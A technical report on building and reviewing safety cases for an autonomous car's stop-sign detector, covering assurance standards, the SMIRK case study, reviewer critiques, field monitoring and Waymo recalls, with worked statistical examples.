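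Sensors fail in different ways, but sometimes at the same time. Lidar uses light, as cameras do, so bad weather can weaken both, as it did in the *Safety2Drive* simulations. Radar passes through fog with little loss because its wavelength is hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. But ordinary car radar produces a coarse image, cannot read a stop sign, and has trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a metal plate in the road, which can cause false braking.

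How much a second sensor adds depends on how often it fails at the same time as the cameras. Suppose that in fog the cameras miss 10 percent of stopped vehicles and the lidar misses 5 percent. A car that brakes when either of them reports a vehicle will miss 0.5 percent if the failures are independent, but 5 percent if the lidar fails only when the cameras do too. To find out how often the failures coincide, a manufacturer has to drive both sensors through the same fog and count the vehicles that both miss, because testing each sensor separately doesn't measure this.

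Reports of Tesla's internal discussions give its critics some support. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which draws on Electrek, reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. The article also reports that Musk accepted in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but thought no available radar was good enough. Cost has also become a weaker objection to adding lidar. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar units now cost on the order of a thousand yuan in China, and that carmakers there fit them to cars in the 100,000-yuan class.

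Radar might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, because it measures such a vehicle's distance and speed directly. The crash reports cannot confirm this, because a car without radar records no data showing what radar would have detected. Tests that send the same car towards a stopped vehicle in fog, dust and low sun, with its radar on and then off, would provide better evidence.

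The choice of sensors matters less for detecting stop signs than for detecting stopped vehicles. Only a camera can read an unmapped sign, so even a car with radar and lidar has to slow down or stop when its cameras can no longer do so. A camera-only car can in principle be just as safe if it slows down or stops early enough, but it will drive less often in bad weather. Its manufacturer has to show that the car recognises in time when its cameras can no longer see well enough, in each condition and at each speed that the ODD allows.

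## Writing and reviewing the safety case

The safety case combines a manufacturer's evidence into one argument that the car is safe. For a stop-sign detector, this evidence includes data checks, test scores in fog, results from adversarial attacks and monitor logs, none of which is sufficient on its own. An assessor then looks for flaws in the argument.

### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

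A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1 percent of stop signs when visibility is at least 200 metres". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as 300 approaches in fog without a miss. The argument is the set of reasons why the record supports the claim, in this case that someone measured the visibility, that the approaches were independent, and that the signs resembled those on the car's route. Context specifies what the claim refers to, including the versions of the software and of the operational design domain (ODD). Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on but does not support, such as that the car encounters about 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles.

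Many engineers draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies GSN to the same stop-sign detector. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". A "strategy" explains how a goal is divided into smaller goals, and engineers keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly. A symbol marks any goal that still lacks support, so a reviewer can see where to start.

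Reviewers should check most closely how each goal is divided into smaller ones. A manufacturer might divide "the detector works in all the weather and light in the ODD" into goals for rain, fog, glare and darkness, and support each with good tests. All four can be true while the detector still fails in fog at night. At every division, reviewers should ask whether the larger goal could be false even if all the smaller ones are true.

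### AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers a process and argument templates for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team fills in a GSN template and attaches the documents it has produced. Templates save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

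The first AMLAS template includes the assumption that engineers have already derived the right requirements from the vehicle's hazards. If those requirements permit too many missed signs, the car can be unsafe even if the rest of the argument is flawless. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell developers to use AMLAS alongside standards for the wider system.

UL 4600 is one such standard and concerns the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites Koopman's article on the standard, which is subtitled *What to include in an autonomous vehicle safety case*. A manufacturer can use UL 4600 to check its case for missing topics, and AMLAS to build the part about the detector.

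ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument for the AI system. Among other things, developers must justify their refined requirements, give every test a pass or fail criterion, and tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle about any conditions in which the AI system falls short. The five fragments in Hawkins's use case match the first five AMLAS stages and don't cover deployment, when the detector moves to the car's computer. Paterson and colleagues explain that deployment needs evidence too, because the car's software may store the network's weights less precisely, which can make the network perform worse.

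### The stop-sign argument in words

The top claim in the argument below is that a Level 4 car's stop-sign detector meets its safety requirements whenever the car drives within its ODD. The ODD, which serves as context, is limited to mapped roads, speeds up to 50 km/h, surfaces that allow braking at 3 m/s², and visibility of at least 200 metres. Within those limits, the car needs 46 metres to stop gently. The first five rows follow Hawkins's fragments, and the last three cover deployment, attacks and monitoring.

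| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | The remaining risk is acceptable if the car confirms 99 percent of stop signs at least 46 metres away, locates them correctly and rarely reports false ones | Hazard analysis, stopping distances and a check of how many signs the map contains |
| Measurable targets | A model that meets its targets also meets these requirements | Results for whole approaches, and proof that every accepted box gives an accurate position |
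| Data | The images represent British signs, this camera and the conditions in the ODD | Records of place, camera position, weather and labelling checks |
| Choice of model | The chosen model has the best balance of missed and false signs among those that passed | Development log and internal test results |
| Verification | The detector meets its targets in every combination of weather and light in the ODD | Independent tests with measured rain, fog, glare and darkness |
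| Deployment | The detector performs in the car as it did in the tests | The same tests, repeated on the car's own computer |
| Attacks | People who can alter or add signs, but cannot reach the car, do not create an unreasonable risk | Attacks adapted to this detector, and tests of the whole car with and without a map entry |
| Monitoring | The car recognises conditions in which the detector is known to fail, and slows down or stops in time | Detection times, misses and false alarms for each condition |

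The safety case depends mostly on environmental robustness, which is in the verification row. The attack claim covers only the attackers it describes, so a separate claim is needed for someone who breaks into the car's software.

The numbers in different rows also have to be consistent. Suppose tests show that the detector needs half of a sign's normal contrast, so that when visibility is 200 metres it can find the sign from 46 metres away. Suppose also that the monitor recognises fog only when visibility has fallen to 150 metres. The detector then finds the sign from only about 35 metres away, which is too close for a car still travelling at 50 km/h to stop gently. Each row may have good evidence, but the argument has a gap when visibility is between 150 and 200 metres. The manufacturer can close the gap by improving the monitor, or by limiting the car to about 42 km/h until it does.

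### One case or two?

A manufacturer can put attacks in the safety argument, as in the table, or write a separate security case and link the two documents.

If the safety case uses a single argument, reviewers can see which claims share a weakness. For example, the car may rely on the same map when fog hides a sign, when someone removes it and when someone puts stickers on it. If a reviewer finds that the map lacks 2 percent of signs, they can trace the gap to every claim it weakens.

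A separate security case is easier to maintain because new attacks can appear at any time, whereas the effects of fog on a camera don't change, and because different specialists judge the two kinds of evidence. The manufacturer can also restrict access to attack patterns that work. But two separate documents can both miss the same hazard. Suppose the security team accepts the risk from altered signs because the vehicle will detect them using its map, while the safety team excludes temporary signs from its claim about the map. Then neither document covers an altered stop sign at roadworks, even though each is internally consistent.

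It makes sense to keep altered and false stop signs in the safety argument, because they lead to the same hazards as bad weather and the defences overlap. Confidential test details and break-ins to the car's software fit better in a linked security case. The link should specify the threat model and its version, what each case takes from the other, and which discoveries reopen both cases.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

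*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system whose software and data are also published. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If the detection passes this check and a rule-based plausibility check, the car brakes.

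The ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors and speeds up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed or stands still. Even so, the safety case contains the full set of 34 AMLAS documents.

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images.

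| Measure | Limit in the results | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

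The first two rows are percentages of all images. About 4 percent of the images within 80 metres show no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96 percent in the first row.

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding a check for unfamiliar inputs solved that problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. According to the published figures, about 92 percent of the additional misses involved the only man in the verification set, a construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08 to 3.8 percent, while the only woman's stayed at about 0.1 percent. The training images showed three people in casual or business clothes, so the check may have rejected the worker because of his clothing. The average miss rate still meets the limit, but a real car that tended to miss road workers would need more work before approval.

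The last row of the table shows another problem: the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-frame runs, but the results use a limit of 3 percent. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit. One of the figures may be a mistake, and a reviewer would need to know which limit the team had agreed on before testing.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK met its requirement to begin braking even in these two collisions, so the requirement alone cannot support a claim that pedestrians are safe. The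 car never braked for the cubes, cones and other simple shapes in the tests.

Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence for the learned component only within this ODD. They state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They leave out deliberate attacks and have not systematically analysed how the case would carry over to real roads. They also point out that their simulator contains only what someone adds, so the tests include little that could be mistaken for a person. SMIRK is valuable mainly because outsiders can check the argument against the data, which reveals the problems with the construction worker and the 3 percent limit.

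### How a reviewer attacks the argument

A reviewer of the stop-sign case looks for ways a claim could be false even though its evidence is genuine, and Hawkins's example contains several.

The detector was trained on images from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain. The internal test images are also German, so a good score on them cannot reveal problems specific to Britain. The developers also started from a network trained for an autonomous truck, reasoning that trucks and cars drive through similar scenes. This is a smaller concern because tests of the finished detector would show any resulting harm. To address the first concern, the manufacturer needs at least 300 approaches to different British stop signs without a miss, using the car's own camera in its final position. It also needs to test the detector on British streets without stop signs to measure false detections.

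The fog evidence consists of images with artificial haze. Paterson and colleagues describe their plot, which has the same limit of 0.5, as an "illustrative example", so a manufacturer must replace it with measurements of its own detector on a defined haze scale and check those measurements against real fog. The most useful checks would be approaches with visibility measured at just over 200 metres, where the ODD ends.

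The detection rate is calculated per frame, but errors come in runs. With the check for unfamiliar inputs, SMIRK missed about 2 percent of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4 percent of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 2.3 percent, about six times as high. One likely cause is a rule that an object stays rejected once the check has rejected it. A manufacturer can address this objection by reporting the share of whole approaches on which the car confirms the sign in time, and the longest run of misses in each condition. The reviewer should also check that no sign appears in both the training and test data, as Borg and colleagues did for video sequences when they divided their development data.

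Developers who choose their own tests can mislead themselves without cheating. Suppose they train 50 models that each miss 5 percent of stop signs, and test them all on the same 240 images. If the models' errors are independent, the best performer will probably miss only about five signs, or 2 percent, by chance. The developers will then choose that model and report less than half its true miss rate. NCC Group, a security consultancy, warns that unqualified safety goals invite companies to "cherry-pick data and declare victory".

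Hawkins's separate verification set guards against this if the developers cannot see it and do not repeatedly use it to choose models. A reviewer can go further by choosing the test junctions and weather after the manufacturer has frozen the software, and by asking for a list of every test, including those the detector failed. SMIRK's independent testers used new pedestrians, but took them from the small catalogue of figures in the developers' simulator.

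A certificate may also cover the wrong kind of change. If the manufacturer supports its attack claim with a smoothing certificate, the reviewer can accept the mathematics and still reject the certificate as evidence about stickers. A certificate for patches would be relevant if it covered the size, number and position of stickers in the threat model. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs results from strong attacks designed for its detector, including tests in which the whole car approaches printed signs at normal speed. If the manufacturer relies on a map as the defence, the tests must include a sign that is missing from the map.

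### Confirmation bias

Critics object that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, has argued that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants approval, and a long, orderly document can make weak evidence look convincing.

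In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers in its design, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The review also criticised the independent adviser for failing to check the work properly.

Independent review is the usual answer to this criticism, but the Nimrod shows that it is not always enough. A reviewer needs enough time and access to repeat some of the analysis, and must be free to refuse approval. Borg and colleagues had formal inspections and a separate test team, yet their paper still contains the two different limits for runs of missed frames.

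A second reply is to record the objections in the safety case itself. Assurance 2.0, the approach behind *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), calls them "defeaters". For the fog claim, a defeater might be "real fog hides signs that the detector finds in artificial haze". The team would leave it open until it had results from real fog, then record whether those results refuted the objection or required a change to the ODD. Keeping this record makes awkward questions harder to forget. But the team can fill it with objections that are easy to answer, so outside reviewers should add their own and decide when the team has answered each one.

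Some doubt will remain even after a good review. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, attribute this to the complexity of the systems and their surroundings, and call for being open about how strong each claim is. For the stop-sign detector, that could mean writing "the detector missed no signs in 300 approaches, so its miss rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence" instead of "the detector is reliable in fog".

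These replies reduce the bias but don't remove it. A safety case still has an advantage over a collection of test reports, because an outsider can see which step to dispute. This only helps if outsiders read the safety case and can obtain the data.

### When there is no separate detector

All the claims about the stop-sign detector assume that the car has a detector. An end-to-end model goes straight from camera image to driving decision and may never produce a box around a sign. Its manufacturer would then have no boxes to check against Hawkins's requirement for 95 percent of frames or his target for mean average precision. Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning for perception and prediction and needs further work for other kinds of machine learning.

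The manufacturer can instead make its claim about behaviour, such as "the car stops at 99.98 percent of stop signs". This is closer to what matters for safety, but it takes much more testing. Suppose a conventional car's detector misses 1 percent of signs and its map lacks 2 percent. If these errors are independent, both fail at one sign in 5,000. Testers can support the two separate figures with about 300 approaches and 150 map checks. Showing the same failure rate for an end-to-end car takes about 15,000 approaches without a failure, or 150,000 miles at 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The manufacturer of a conventional car can avoid that driving only if it can justify treating the errors as independent.

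In October 2026, Japan proposed a way for the UN working group on automated driving to deal with end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan sees benefits in their flexible responses to traffic and in lower costs, partly because they depend less on high-definition maps. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace how the software's label for Elaine Herzberg kept changing, but an end-to-end model may leave no such record.

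Japan suggests that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them and any special requirements for end-to-end systems, and finally consider amending the rules. The proposal contains no technical requirements yet. The reduced use of maps deserves particular attention because, in the stop-sign argument, the map is the best defence against hidden and altered signs. A manufacturer that removes the map needs another defence against them.

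Some end-to-end models can also report the objects they detect, but these reports alone don't show that the objects affect the driving. A model might report a stop sign and drive past it, or stop because the car ahead did. Testers would have to remove or change the sign in otherwise identical scenes and check whether the report and the driving both change.

Researchers are already adapting safety cases to these models. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes a case study of end-to-end development and divides the safety argument by development phase and by factors such as people, methods and measurement. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers models that combine vision, language and driving actions. An argument based on how a team built its model can show that the work was careful, but it still needs evidence of how the car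 drives.

The manufacturer could also add an independent safeguard, such as a conventional stop-sign detector and a map that can together make the car brake. Hawkins's argument would then apply to the safeguard. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that assurance should concentrate on the "safe use of AI" in a whole system rather than on "safe AI". The safeguard brings back some of the cost that end-to-end driving was meant to save, and false detections could make the car brake unnecessarily. For stop signs, the safety case is still easier to defend with the safeguard, because a reviewer can test the safeguard separately and then check whether it fails at the same signs as the main model.

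## Keeping the safety case valid after release

A safety case contains predictions about the road, and cars in service test them from the first day. Suppose 1,000 cars with the stop-sign detector each drive 100 miles a day and encounter 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles. Together they make 10,000 approaches a day, more than 30 times the 300 in the pre-release test.

Even an overall miss rate that matches the prediction can hide errors. In the invented example used earlier, fog occurred on 2 percent of approaches, the detector missed one sign in ten in fog, and the overall miss rate was 0.4 percent. If fog actually occurs on 1 percent of approaches and the detector misses one sign in five in fog, the overall rate is still 0.4 percent. The manufacturer would see the rate it expected, although its detector's miss rate in fog is twice what the safety case states.

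The manufacturer can also use field data to test whether the map and the detector fail independently. If the map lacks 2 percent of signs and the detector misses 1 percent, independent errors would leave about two signs a day both unmapped and undetected. If the detector misses only signs that the map also lacks, perhaps because hedges hid them from the mapping car too, that number would be 100. Comparing detections with the map cannot reveal these cases, so the manufacturer needs another source, such as a road authority's list of signs or staff who review random video.

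### Leading and lagging indicators

A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count events that can come before harm, such as near misses. A manufacturer might use these indicators for the stop-sign detector.

| Indicator | Type | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs | Leading | Compare the detector's results with the signs on the map |
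| Late detections | Leading | Count approaches at 50 km/h on which the car confirms the sign less than 46 metres away |
| ODD exits noticed too late | Leading | Use stored images to find when visibility fell below 200 metres, and compare that with when the car responded |
| Braking for false signs | Leading | Review images from each time the car braked for a sign that is not on the map |
| Crashes at stop signs | Lagging | Collect crash reports and insurance claims |

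Each indicator needs a limit and a planned response before release. For example, if late detections exceed 1 percent in fog, the manufacturer might lower the cars' speed in fog the same day and reopen the related claim in the safety case. Comparing detections with a map produces false alarms, because a sign that a road crew has removed looks like a missed detection until someone checks.

A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 analysis in which the European Commission tested this on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of ordinary people driving in the United States that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The Commission used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well indicators separated crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision, which also accounts for closing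 speed, scored 0.832.

An AUC of 0.883 means that if someone picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the indicator shows more danger for the crash 88.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. If the indicator's values for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 percent of crashes would also flag about 20 percent of normal driving. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would flag about 2,500 harmless stretches for every crash it caught.

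Such an indicator can show that a fleet is following other vehicles more closely than it did last month, but it identifies individual dangerous events poorly. An assessor should also ask how long before impact the measurements were taken, because any two vehicles are close together just before they collide. Neither indicator would react to a car that drives through a stop sign at an empty junction, so a perception team still needs to count missed signs directly.

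### What reaches the regulator

Guidance on the UN rules links some in-service reports to the safety case. Under a July 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car counts as failing to reach a mitigated risk condition if it does not respond as its safety case describes. The working group postponed deciding what to do when a car stops as designed but where it stops contributes to a collision. It also plans to cover leading indicators in the second drafting phase. A UK paper from September still offers three options for what one type of feature should record after it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The choice matters for finding exits that the car noticed too late.

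In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. The amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag, if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact. Companies that run automated driving systems must also report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is above a threshold. The order does not cover perception failures that do not lead to a crash, such as a missed stop sign at an empty junction.

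NHTSA's investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) began with a report under the order. Driving past a stopped school bus is not a crash, so media reports prompted the agency's investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 such incidents that the Austin school district had documented.

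Crash reports can be incomplete even when the law requires them. In its investigation of Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. If a manufacturer's software detects only 60 percent of its crashes, the reported crash rate will be 40 percent too low, even if the mileage figures are accurate.

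A manufacturer can estimate how many crashes it has missed by comparing its own list with a second one. Suppose its software flags 60 crashes and insurance claims reveal 40, with 30 crashes on both lists. The software has found three-quarters of the insured crashes. If the lists are independent, it has found about three-quarters of all crashes, so the true total is about 80. The two lists contain 70 different crashes, so about ten are missing from both. If both lists tend to miss minor crashes, the number missing is higher.

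### Waymo's recalls since December 2025

Waymo's recalls show what happens when experience contradicts a safety argument. Waymo does not describe the recalls as failed assumptions, so the third column is an interpretation of its accounts.

| Recall | What the cars did | Assumption that failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, 3,067 vehicles | Slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights flashed | A new way of predicting traffic would not disturb other behaviour | Software update |
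| May 2026, 3,791 vehicles | Detected floodwater on a faster road, slowed and drove on | Slowing down was a sufficient response | Weather and map restrictions, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026, 3,871 vehicles | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | The car would learn of a closure in time and give it priority | Software update, better information on planned closures and more remote assistance |
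| November 2026, 4,488 vehicles | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | The earlier changes were enough | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November 2026, 4,488 vehicles | Moved off after something hid a police officer who was directing traffic | The officer would stay in view | Software update |

The last case resembles one in which a lorry hides a stop sign after the detector has found it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision and that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

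The flood restrictions had a gap because they depended on predicting where water would collect. AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer that question. On 18 November, Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m.

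### The move onto freeways

The construction-zone recalls came after Waymo extended its ODD. The company opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. By May 2026 it also served freeways in Miami (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

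Higher speeds alone make much of the evidence from city streets inadequate for freeways. With the same delay and gentle braking as before, a car at 65 mph needs about 170 metres to stop, compared with 46 metres at 50 km/h. Freeways also have closed ramps and long rows of cones, and a mistake can put the car among workers on foot.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) starts with one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Both the cars' perception of the signs and whatever information they had about planned closures had therefore failed to keep them out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

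On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better detection would not have solved the second problem, because the software can recognise the cones and still rate driving between them as safer.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to issue a recall. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Installation began on 16 June, freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. The recall report includes no test results or pass criterion for the fix, and NHTSA's form has no field for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo tested the fix on unfamiliar closures or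 mainly on those that had caused the recall.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents after the fix, between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 that Waymo listed over 38 days in spring. The fix clearly did not remove the hazard, and nobody can say whether it reduced the rate without the number of freeway miles and closures in each period. After California's freeway ban, Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide.

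A short period without late responses to closures is weak evidence that a fix worked, because late responses come in clusters. Suppose a fleet has one cluster every two weeks on average, at random times. Even if the fix does nothing, there is a 37 percent chance that the next two weeks will pass without a cluster. The chance of six weeks without one is 5 percent. A better check is to release the fix to a few cars first and count every closure they meet, including those they handle correctly. The manufacturer should also decide beforehand how many late responses would stop the rollout.

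### What to repeat after a change

The school-bus recall is a useful example for change control, a company's process for deciding what to retest before it releases a modified system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars already had features to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes treated the car as being in a bus's way, and the car drove on, although the rule about giving way had not changed.

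Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known school-bus event on 22 September, before police had issued any citation for this behaviour. Engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and the first cars received a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first event. Leading indicators therefore revealed the problem without a collision having occurred. The fix was less successful. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo had finished installing it, so NHTSA is now investigating whether it was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and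 pursues it.

For the stop-sign detector, the work to repeat depends on which claims a change could make false.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New camera | The training images resemble what the camera records, and the measured limits for fog and glare still apply | Data checks, distance accuracy, all weather tests, attacks and monitor thresholds |
| Retrained model | Any earlier test result, including those for clear daylight | Full verification on new signs, attacks designed for the new model, monitor tests and whole-car tests |
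| Extension to snow | The car can stop within the distance at which it detects a sign, and the sign's face is visible | Hazard analysis, stopping distances, data, weather tests and fallback manoeuvres |
| Another country | Signs, units, road layout and other drivers' habits match the evidence | ODD description, data, maps, road tests and legal approval |

Snow lengthens a car's stopping distance, so the detector's requirements change even before anyone tests it in snow. If snow limits braking to 1.5 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 78 metres to stop instead of 46. A detector that needs half of a sign's normal contrast can find the sign from 78 metres only when visibility is at least 340 metres, so the earlier 200-metre visibility limit is no longer safe at that speed. The manufacturer could keep that limit by reducing the top speed to 37 km/h, but would still have to deal with signs whose lettering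 is covered by snow.

For a retrained model, the manufacturer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded approaches. Suppose the old model misses 50 signs out of 10,000 and the new one misses 40. The new model may have found 30 signs that the old one missed, but missed 20 that the old one found. If most of those 20 are in fog, the new model is worse in fog despite its better total. Replaying recordings cannot show how the whole car would behave, because a different decision changes what happens next. The school-bus problem therefore needs simulation or track tests in which the car can move off.

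Regulators have not settled how much of the work on model updates after release they should review. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators oversee AI by auditing a company's processes, including its data, verification and change control, instead of approving each model update. This would let manufacturers fix a dangerous detector quickly. But an audit can confirm that a company has a retesting procedure without showing that the latest model passed the right tests. A sensible compromise would let small updates go ahead under audited procedures and require the authority's review when an update changes the ODD, the sensors or a claim in the safety case.

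### What fleet mileage can prove

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule as for missed signs, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

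Fleets are now large enough to cover such distances. If 4,488 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would reach 275 million miles in about 20 months. But those miles would all test the same system only if the cars did not change in that time. Waymo's faulty school-bus release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix. At 100 miles a day, 3,067 cars would have driven some 15 million miles in those weeks, about 6 percent of the distance required. Adding up mileage from many releases makes sense only if the manufacturer can show that updates have not made the car more dangerous.

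Comparisons based on injuries need less mileage than those based on deaths, because injuries are more common. Rivers reports Waymo's latest claim, from September 2026, that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's earlier figures of 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80 percent fewer with any injury. Such large differences are good evidence that Waymo's ordinary driving is safer, provided the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads in similar conditions. Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar, maps and remote assistance, so these figures are not evidence that driving with cameras alone is safer.

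A fleet with an excellent average safety record can also have a serious weakness in rare weather. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and an automated fleet has one over the same distance, which is 95 percent fewer. Suppose also that 0.5 percent of that distance, or 500,000 miles, is driven in fog. At their average rate, human drivers would have 0.1 serious crashes in 500,000 miles. If the fleet's only crash happened in fog, its observed rate there is ten times the human average. One crash is too few to establish the fleet's true rate in fog, but the 95 percent figure does not rule out a serious weakness there.

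The fleet would need to drive 15 million foggy miles without a serious crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it matches the human average in fog. At the same share of fog, 4,488 cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 18 years to cover that distance, and longer if the operator parks them whenever fog is thick. The rate of missed stop signs can be measured much sooner. The same cars would approach stop signs 300 times in about 3,000 foggy miles, or less than two days of average driving. Those approaches would still have to cover many signs and several foggy mornings.
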